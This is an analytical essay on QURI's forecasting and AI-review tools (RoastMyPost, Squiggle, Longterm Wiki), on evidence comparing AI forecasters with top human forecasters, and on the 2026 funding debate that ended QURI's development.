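Many readers who tried RoastMyPost on their own writing complained of false alarms. It marked a sentence in one Effective Altruism Forum author's introduction as an unsupported claim, although most of the post went on to support it. A philosophy blogger had written that a certain view lacked empirical support, and the tool flagged that statement as lacking empirical support. A reader of *Announcing RoastMyPost* on LessWrong reported that the fallacy check had flagged GPT-5 and Grok 4 as nonexistent. Gooen explained that this check did not search the web, so it was likely to make mistakes about anything newer than the model's training data.

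The tool also found real mistakes. One LessWrong author used it to correct a typo and a misstatement about how language models process text. Several readers planned to keep using the tool. Another user praised its spelling corrections but found it more useful overall just to give Claude the post and a prompt.

Gooen said he had chosen to show too many errors instead of too few. When real errors are rare, most of the flags an author has to investigate can be false alarms. Suppose a post makes 100 factual claims and five are wrong. A checker catches four of the five but also flags 10 of the 95 correct claims. It is right about 89 of the 100 claims, yet 10 of its 14 flags are false alarms. The Forum author similarly complained that having true claims confirmed did not help him much if the tool marked other true claims as false and found almost nothing that needed an edit.

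The software splits a post into chunks and analyses each separately, and one reader blamed this for the misreadings. He suggested a second pass over the whole post. Gooen replied that the fallacy check already ended with one, which removed some of the comments. The misreadings remained after that pass, so the chunks cannot be the only cause. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, seemed a bit better at this check but cost much more, and Gooen guessed that a deep review by an AI agent might cost $10 to $50 per 5,000 words. He considered the tool good enough to flag issues for a person to check, but not reliable enough to be treated as authoritative. Models have improved a lot since the tool's launch, so these complaints may not apply to the same design with a current model.

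### Comparing a language model with paid reviewers

The Unjournal, which pays experts to review economics and policy research, has begun to test how a language model compares with a competent human reviewer. The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal*, an application to Coefficient Giving, gives preliminary results for 55 papers, each rated by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and at least two human reviewers. The model's ratings correlated with the human ones at about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the criterion, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect correlation.

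The model therefore tended to favour the same papers as the experts but often disagreed about individual ones. GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, also disagreed with the experts about a study of forest regeneration, placing it at the 87th percentile, while they placed it at the 50th. Whether 0.5 is a good result depends on how closely the reviewers agree, because a model cannot match two reviewers who gave different ratings.

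The Unjournal also checked whether the model raised the criticisms that its human reviewers considered most important. GPT-5 Pro matched the criticisms and judged that the reviewing model had raised all of the important ones for one paper, 88% for two others and 40% for a fourth. Some of the matches look wrong. For one paper, GPT-5 Pro reported 90% agreement between two different criticisms. The human reviewers had found an error in converting units, whereas the model had criticised the wording of a question, a flaw the paper's authors had already acknowledged. GPT-5 Pro also reported a 75% match for the most serious objection to the forest study, although the model seems to have missed it. The coverage figures are too unreliable to use until people have checked the matches.

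The Unjournal spends about $1,700 on the reviews of one paper and estimates that reliable AI reviewing could cut this to about $400.

### Longterm Wiki

Gooen's main project in 2026 was Longterm Wiki. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supported his work that year, describes it as a structured knowledge base of organisations, debates and track records in AI safety. Language models wrote most of the wiki.

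Longterm Wiki's page on Squiggle has tables of facts such as the licence and version number. Both links in its table of key links are wrong. The "official website" link leads to Wiktionary's entry for the word "squiggle", and the Wikipedia link leads to *Mr. Squiggle*, an Australian children's television programme about a puppet. RoastMyPost's link check would not have caught either mistake, because both pages exist.

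Two bad links on one page are not enough to estimate an error rate for the whole wiki. But QURI made Squiggle, so its staff were unusually well placed to notice a mistake on this page. Nobody has maintained the wiki since May 2026, the month before QURI stopped new development. The field changes so quickly that even pages that were correct when written will go out of date.

### Opinion fuzzing

In *Opinion Fuzzing* (2025), Gooen proposed asking a language model a question many times and studying how its answers differ. In software testing, "fuzzing" means feeding a program many varied inputs to see how it behaves.

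He cited an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes alone shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small and now old model, by up to 76 percentage points. But *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, were still quite sensitive to rewording that kept the meaning the same.

In Gooen's example, a user asks five models the same question in 20 wordings and has them answer each wording from four perspectives, such as those of an energy analyst and a climate investor. This makes 400 queries, which at the time would have cost $0.11 with the cheapest model on his list and $3.80 with the most expensive. The user then sorts the answers by model, wording and perspective to see which of these affect the answers. In a more speculative version, a language model plans the work, using 50 queries for a broad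 survey and another 300 to examine whatever looks odd.

In a smaller invented example, three models estimate the chance that a city will open a new tram line by the end of 2027.

| | "Will it open?" | "Is opening achievable?" | "Will it open?", answered as a sceptical engineer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 72% | 48% | 60% |
| Model B | 64% | 74% | 54% | 64% |
| Model C | 50% | 64% | 48% | 54% |
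| Average | 58% | 70% | 50% | 59% |

Asking one model once could have produced an answer anywhere from 48% to 74%. In the table, the word "achievable" adds 12 points, slightly more than the 10-point gap between the highest and lowest models. The table does not show which wording gives the more accurate answer. Gooen's example, about American solar capacity, ends with an estimate adjusted for "identified biases", but a wording that produces higher answers than the rest is not necessarily less accurate.

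Close agreement would not show that the models were right either. All three might have learned from the same optimistic press releases about the tram. Suppose each answer is typically 20 points away from the best possible estimate, and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n answers then has a typical error of

20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

and the individual answers typically differ from their own average by about 20 × √(1 − ρ). With 400 answers, this gives:

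| Correlation between errors | Typical spread of the answers | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 | 14 points | 14 points |
| 0.9 | 6 points | 19 points |

If the errors are independent, averaging removes nearly all of the error. As the correlation rises, the answers move closer together while their average gets worse. At a correlation of 0.9, the 400 answers agree closely, but their average is typically off by 19 points, and further queries barely help because every answer includes the shared error. Gooen acknowledged this limit. Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models are less independent than they look.

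He also wanted the simulated perspectives tested before they became a core part of the method. Metaculus has tried simulated perspectives in one informal bot and in an unpublished experiment with 30 questions, and saw little or no improvement. Simple averaging has more support. Gooen noted that 76% of the prize winners surveyed after Metaculus's contest for forecasting bots in late 2024 had queried a model repeatedly and taken the mean or median.

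### Resolving forecasting questions

Someone has to look up what happened before a forecast can be scored, which is slow for thousands of questions. Gooen suggested in *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting* (2024) that standard AI packages could do this even for subjective questions, and explored the idea at an early stage in *AI for Resolving Forecasting Questions* (January 2025). In such a system, a language model receives the question and its rules, looks for evidence and returns an answer, which ordinary code can use to score the forecasts.

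*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a later formal test by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. Language models wrote and resolved 1,499 forecasting questions. The paper estimates that about 96% of the questions were unambiguous and about 95% of the resolutions were correct.

A 5% error rate in resolutions can make a good forecaster's Brier score much worse. A forecaster who always gives 95% to what really happens would score 0.0025 with perfect resolutions, but 0.0475 if a random 5% of them were wrong. Comparisons between forecasters are less affected because everyone is scored against the same wrong answers. FutureSearch could still measure an improvement from 0.141 to 0.132 when its system split questions into smaller ones. It also found that AI agents had trouble resolving questions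 that required proof that something had not happened. These errors are not random, and they could favour a forecaster built on the same model as the resolver if both misread the evidence in the same way.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as asking a model about future events and scoring its predictions as the answers arrive. Since this can take months or years, researchers often use questions whose answers already exist. But a model may have seen an answer in training, or its search may return a page updated after the event. Researchers can also keep adjusting a system until it does well on old questions. Questions about future events avoid these problems because their answers don't exist yet.

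Metaculus makes the most direct live comparison in its FutureEval tournaments, where a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) gives the bot team's score for each season so far. A score below zero means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
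|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score roughly −20 if they gave the true outcome 57% and the professionals gave it 70%. A score of −0.26 corresponds to 69.8% from the bots against 70% from the professionals.

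Wilson's spring report, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), already found professionals and bots close, and the change by summer was not statistically significant. The summer result does not prove that they are equal. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from about 6.5 points in the professionals' favour to 6 in the bots'. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the top ten, so adding more bots does not help if most of them are weak.

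ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems probably matched superforecasters. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objected that this compared improving AI systems with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute had listed the same caveat and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

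Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found another problem with the benchmark's prediction-market questions, which give forecasters the current market price. By August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than they would have by copying that price. None had beaten it after Dominus corrected for the chance that, among so many forecasters, some would do well by luck. These questions therefore give little evidence that any forecaster, human or machine, is adding information beyond the market price.

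In the Metaculus Cup, a live contest open to people and bots, humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that AI held five of the top ten places in late August, during the summer contest. He works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck has a large effect on the ranking. In November, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) went further, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT were only about six months behind the specialised systems. The evidence from FutureEval is stronger for AI equalling top humans than for AI beating them.

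It is less clear how far this skill extends to other kinds of question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, citing 212 sources, after a run that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The three forecasts are close, but nobody can score them until 2040, and all of them may rely on the same published evidence.

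Conditional questions are even harder to score. Alexander gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party will win, so nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A donor who wants to know what a grant would achieve faces the same problem, and QURI built most of its estimation tools for such questions.

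## The funding dispute and the end of QURI's development, 2026

Grants to QURI were hard to evaluate for the same reason, since nobody could observe how its users would have reasoned without its tools. There was still a promising source of such grants late in 2025, when Coefficient Giving opened a request for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It planned to spend $8–10 million, typically $100,000 to $1 million per project.

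The request suited QURI well. Coefficient Giving wanted tools that build forecasting models, partly because a written model lets others inspect a forecaster's reasoning, and it named Squiggle AI as an existing example. It also wanted fact-checkers and argument analysers, which roughly describes RoastMyPost, and it thanked Gooen, among others, for helpful discussions. But it said it would have more confidence in applicants who had built products with many users, or who could show that people making high-stakes decisions wanted the project. Guesstimate gave QURI some claim to having built a widely used product, but QURI had little evidence of demand from such decision-makers.

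Applications closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, whose staff were handling the request. It said it would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice.

Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI, and its staff often predict how their grants will turn out. In March CSDE, a demography centre at the University of Washington, advertised another Coefficient Giving programme in *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026). That programme covers AI for epistemics and forecasting, but it pays for things like fellowships, courses and conferences, not software. A developer of forecasting tools would now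 probably have to compete with AI safety projects for money from a fund with a different purpose.

### The case against funding forecasting

Marcus Abramovitch welcomed the closure. He had been the top-ranked forecaster for about a year on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. That spring he published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, which he had kept as a draft for three years.

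He estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and he saw little sign that it had led to demonstrably better decisions. He could point to results from other causes, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation. He thought forecasting's supporters, like cryptocurrency enthusiasts, had started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it. His examples of money spent on tooling included "entire programming languages like Squiggle".

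He also argued that if forecasts were useful, most of the money would go to teams of forecasters or to subsidies for markets on important questions. He considered the defence that the early grants were long shots that might have had huge benefits, but replied that a donor who funds long shots must stop when they fail. He theorised that the grants continued because forecasting had become part of the community's culture, as a game that lets people feel useful when they move a market from 57% to 53%.

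That last complaint is about prediction platforms, as is his point that the commercial betting markets Kalshi and Polymarket have raised billions of dollars without charitable funding. Squiggle and Guesstimate have no bets or rankings to keep people using them, and Gooen found only a niche market when he tried to sell Guesstimate.

His other criticisms apply to QURI too. Gooen did start from a problem, that people rarely work out how uncertain their estimates are, but few of the organisations he hoped to help wrote many models. The lack of evidence of influence on decisions may be even more awkward for QURI than for forecasters. Squiggle's largest known project ended when FTX collapsed, and the few models that other organisations published do not show whether anyone decided differently because of them.

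But QURI accounted for very little of the $100 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants to QURI of $200,000 in 2020, $461,000 in 2022 and $62,000 in 2024, and none in 2025 or 2026. With the $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund and the $90,000 for Foretold, that makes about $1 million. This leaves out money from Coefficient Giving, the Foresight Institute and individual donors, but even if their money had doubled the sum, QURI would have received about 2% of Abramovitch's total.

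### The replies

A staff member at the Swift Centre, which uses forecasts to advise organisations, corrected Abramovitch's claim that the centre had received millions of dollars in funding. It had not, and most of its earnings came from organisations that wanted forecasts to inform their decisions. Abramovitch said he had taken his totals from the funder's spreadsheets, and agreed to correct the post. The correction matters to his argument because paying clients are some evidence that forecasts help with real decisions. The same staff member agreed that forecasting had probably received too much money, most of it misspent on platforms and research, but wanted to keep a few hundred thousand dollars in funding for core platforms such as Metaculus, as a public good.

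Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, also shared many of Abramovitch's concerns. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on the safeguards that more capable models need, and had advised senior American national-security officials, but could publish few details. His best public example was a tournament the institute ran. Its forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but did not think this progress would settle their disagreements about AI's effects. These forecasts partly inspired Coefficient Giving, a funder, to ask for proposals for better benchmarks. The immediate result was more measurement, and its value depends on what people do with the new benchmarks.

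Outsiders cannot check the confidential examples, though Rosenberg said the institute shows the details to its funders and lets them judge. One critic thought superforecasters badly underestimated the risk of human extinction from AI, and feared that the institute's advice had therefore made company policies worse. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of that risk by 2100 was 0.38%. Rosenberg answered that the institute's work with companies was mostly about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree, though both groups could be wrong.

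Rosenberg's main argument was that forecasting research should be compared with the work of organisations such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, or of think tanks, whose benefits are also spread widely and hard to measure. The comparison is reasonable for the institute's published studies but not for its confidential advice, which only the client can use. It also suits QURI's free tools, except that a research organisation can count citations, whereas Gooen could not say how many people used Squiggle.

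An employee of Founders Pledge, which has made several forecasting grants, complained that the debate mixed up four kinds of work:

- making forecasts more accurate
- spreading forecasting, for example through new platforms
- building forecasting into influential institutions
- supporting organisations whose forecasts many others find useful

The employee saw little point in making forecasts more precise, since no important institution would respond differently to a 65% forecast than to a 63% one. The employee thought the best case was for building forecasting into institutions. Founders Pledge had recently helped a security think tank start a forecasting practice, and almost everyone interviewed about that grant treated good forecasts as a side effect. They valued the work of writing clear questions, finding out where colleagues disagreed and breaking an argument into parts.

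This is probably the best argument in the exchange for a tool like Squiggle, because writing a model requires much of the same thinking. The objection about precision also has less force for cost-effectiveness estimates, where a better model can change the answer severalfold. But the argument is weaker for Squiggle AI, because a user who gets a finished model in three minutes may never do the thinking that the think tank's staff found valuable.

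A researcher with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said that before running an experiment, she uses forecasts of its results to help work out how many participants she needs. She argued that donors should not fund profitable betting markets but should still fund forecasting infrastructure where an institution would use the forecasts and has no authority to buy them.

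Another forecaster at the Swift Centre agreed that the $100 million had been badly allocated, but on the grounds that it had gone to large institutions and platforms at the expense of smaller and stranger projects. The grant records are consistent with this complaint. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists February 2025 awards to the institute totaling $10.08 million over three years. An average year of that funding is more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave QURI between 2020 and 2024.

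### QURI stops building

Gooen announced on 19 June 2026 that QURI would do no new research or software development. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he wrote that limited budgets for computing power had recently held him back, and that he had become more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon. Google DeepMind had offered him a job working on AI safety, and he expected to do more good there. He started the following week and thought he was unlikely to return to QURI full-time.

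Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost stayed online. QURI promised to pay for hosting, install security updates and review outside contributions when it could. It began formally closing Foretold and Metaforecast, which had not worked for some time. QURI had no full-time staff left, only a couple of part-time contractors, and Gooen remained president of the board. Committed funding would cover servers, software upkeep, legal costs and bookkeeping for at least four years. Gooen also used Claude to organise his unpublished notes, some dating from 2017, and released them.

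A reader offered to take over QURI and expand it, at a cost of about $1 million over two years. Gooen replied that there was not much to take over beyond a simple brand and a small community that knew its history. He was unsure that the reader could raise the money. Fundraising had been "definitely not trivial" for QURI, even though it mostly asked for much less, one year at a time. Most effective altruist funders now concentrated on other areas, such as technical AI safety and biological risks. Two funders interested in QURI's kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, had both "closed fairly quickly". Gooen thought new wealth from Anthropic might change this but had not yet seen it happen.

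Gooen also doubted that Squiggle now offered enough to attract a large company, since stronger language models were "changing the trade-offs around decision tools". He had already moved QURI's research away from structured models for others to reuse, because a language model can write a new one whenever someone needs it.

### Which of the tools are public goods

The usual argument for charitable funding of such tools is that they are public goods, which markets tend to undersupply because people can benefit without paying. Squiggle's code fits the definition well because one person's use doesn't reduce what is available to others, and QURI cannot easily take back what it has published. Programmers can keep using and changing the code whatever happens to QURI.

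The websites fit the definition of a public good less well. An extra visitor to Squiggle Hub costs QURI very little, because Squiggle runs in the visitor's own browser, but QURI could require a password or a fee at any time. Economists call this a club good, meaning that the owner can keep people out but one person's use barely interferes with another's. A website also needs someone to keep it running. After Metaforecast stopped working, its published code was little help to visitors who only wanted to search for forecasts.

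Squiggle AI and RoastMyPost are the least like public goods, because QURI has to pay for a language model every time someone uses them. At Squiggle AI's launch prices of $0.10 to $0.35 a run, $10,000 would have paid for about 29,000 to 100,000 runs. The same sum would buy only 200 to 1,000 deeper reviews of 5,000-word documents, which Gooen guessed might cost $10 to $50 each. Each run leaves less money for other users, and RoastMyPost rations that money through usage limits. Donors who support such a tool are buying a private service for its users.

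Some of these tools' output, such as a published model or a list of errors in an influential report, can still be a public good. Donors could also pay for the software and let users pay for their own runs. Cheaper language models would lower the cost of any given task, though people may respond by asking for longer analyses.

QURI's finances reflect the difference between the tools. Gooen described Guesstimate and Squiggle as cheap to keep running and was not worried about paying for them, but computing budgets were one of his reasons for stopping new work. Calling a tool a public good does not show that it deserves a grant. If it earns no money, the reason may be free riding, but it may also be that few people want the tool.

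### Too little money or too little demand

There was no general shortage of money in QURI's last year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round, up from an earlier estimate of $14–28 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported Foretold, was closing, but *Closing the LTFF* reported that other funders were working out how to spend billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. The fund replacing the LTFF would focus on AI safety and governance but also support forecasting, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

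Some donors also funded work close to QURI's. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Metaculus $750,000, slightly more than all its grants to QURI combined. In 2026 it gave Goodheart Labs $238,000 for AI-written community notes, which add context to misleading posts. The fund lists only successful applicants, so its records do not show whether QURI applied in those years.

Smaller grants were also available. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) lists typical grants of $10,000 to over $300,000 in areas including forecasting. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* describes awards of $1,000 to $10,000, enough to fund a prototype but too little to employ an engineer.

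For Squiggle, weak demand seems the better explanation. QURI was relatively well funded in 2022, when it received $461,000, the sixth-largest grant in that round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Over the next two years it built a working language that few people used. More money would have bought better software sooner, and perhaps the extra training that Gooen thought organisations needed. But if donors have to pay for the training as well as the software, users do not want Squiggle very much.

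Money probably mattered more for the language-model tools. Gooen worked mostly alone in QURI's last year, and RoastMyPost had been public for only six months when he stopped. That was too short a time to learn how many people would rely on it, especially since each improvement to its reviews could make them more expensive. Demand was still uncertain because anyone could paste an essay into Claude and ask for criticism, as one of RoastMyPost's early users preferred to do.

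A larger grant might not have kept Gooen at QURI. It would have eased the limits on computing power, but he would still have believed that advanced AI was coming soon and that he could do more about it at Google DeepMind. QURI had so few staff that his decision to leave was enough to end its development.
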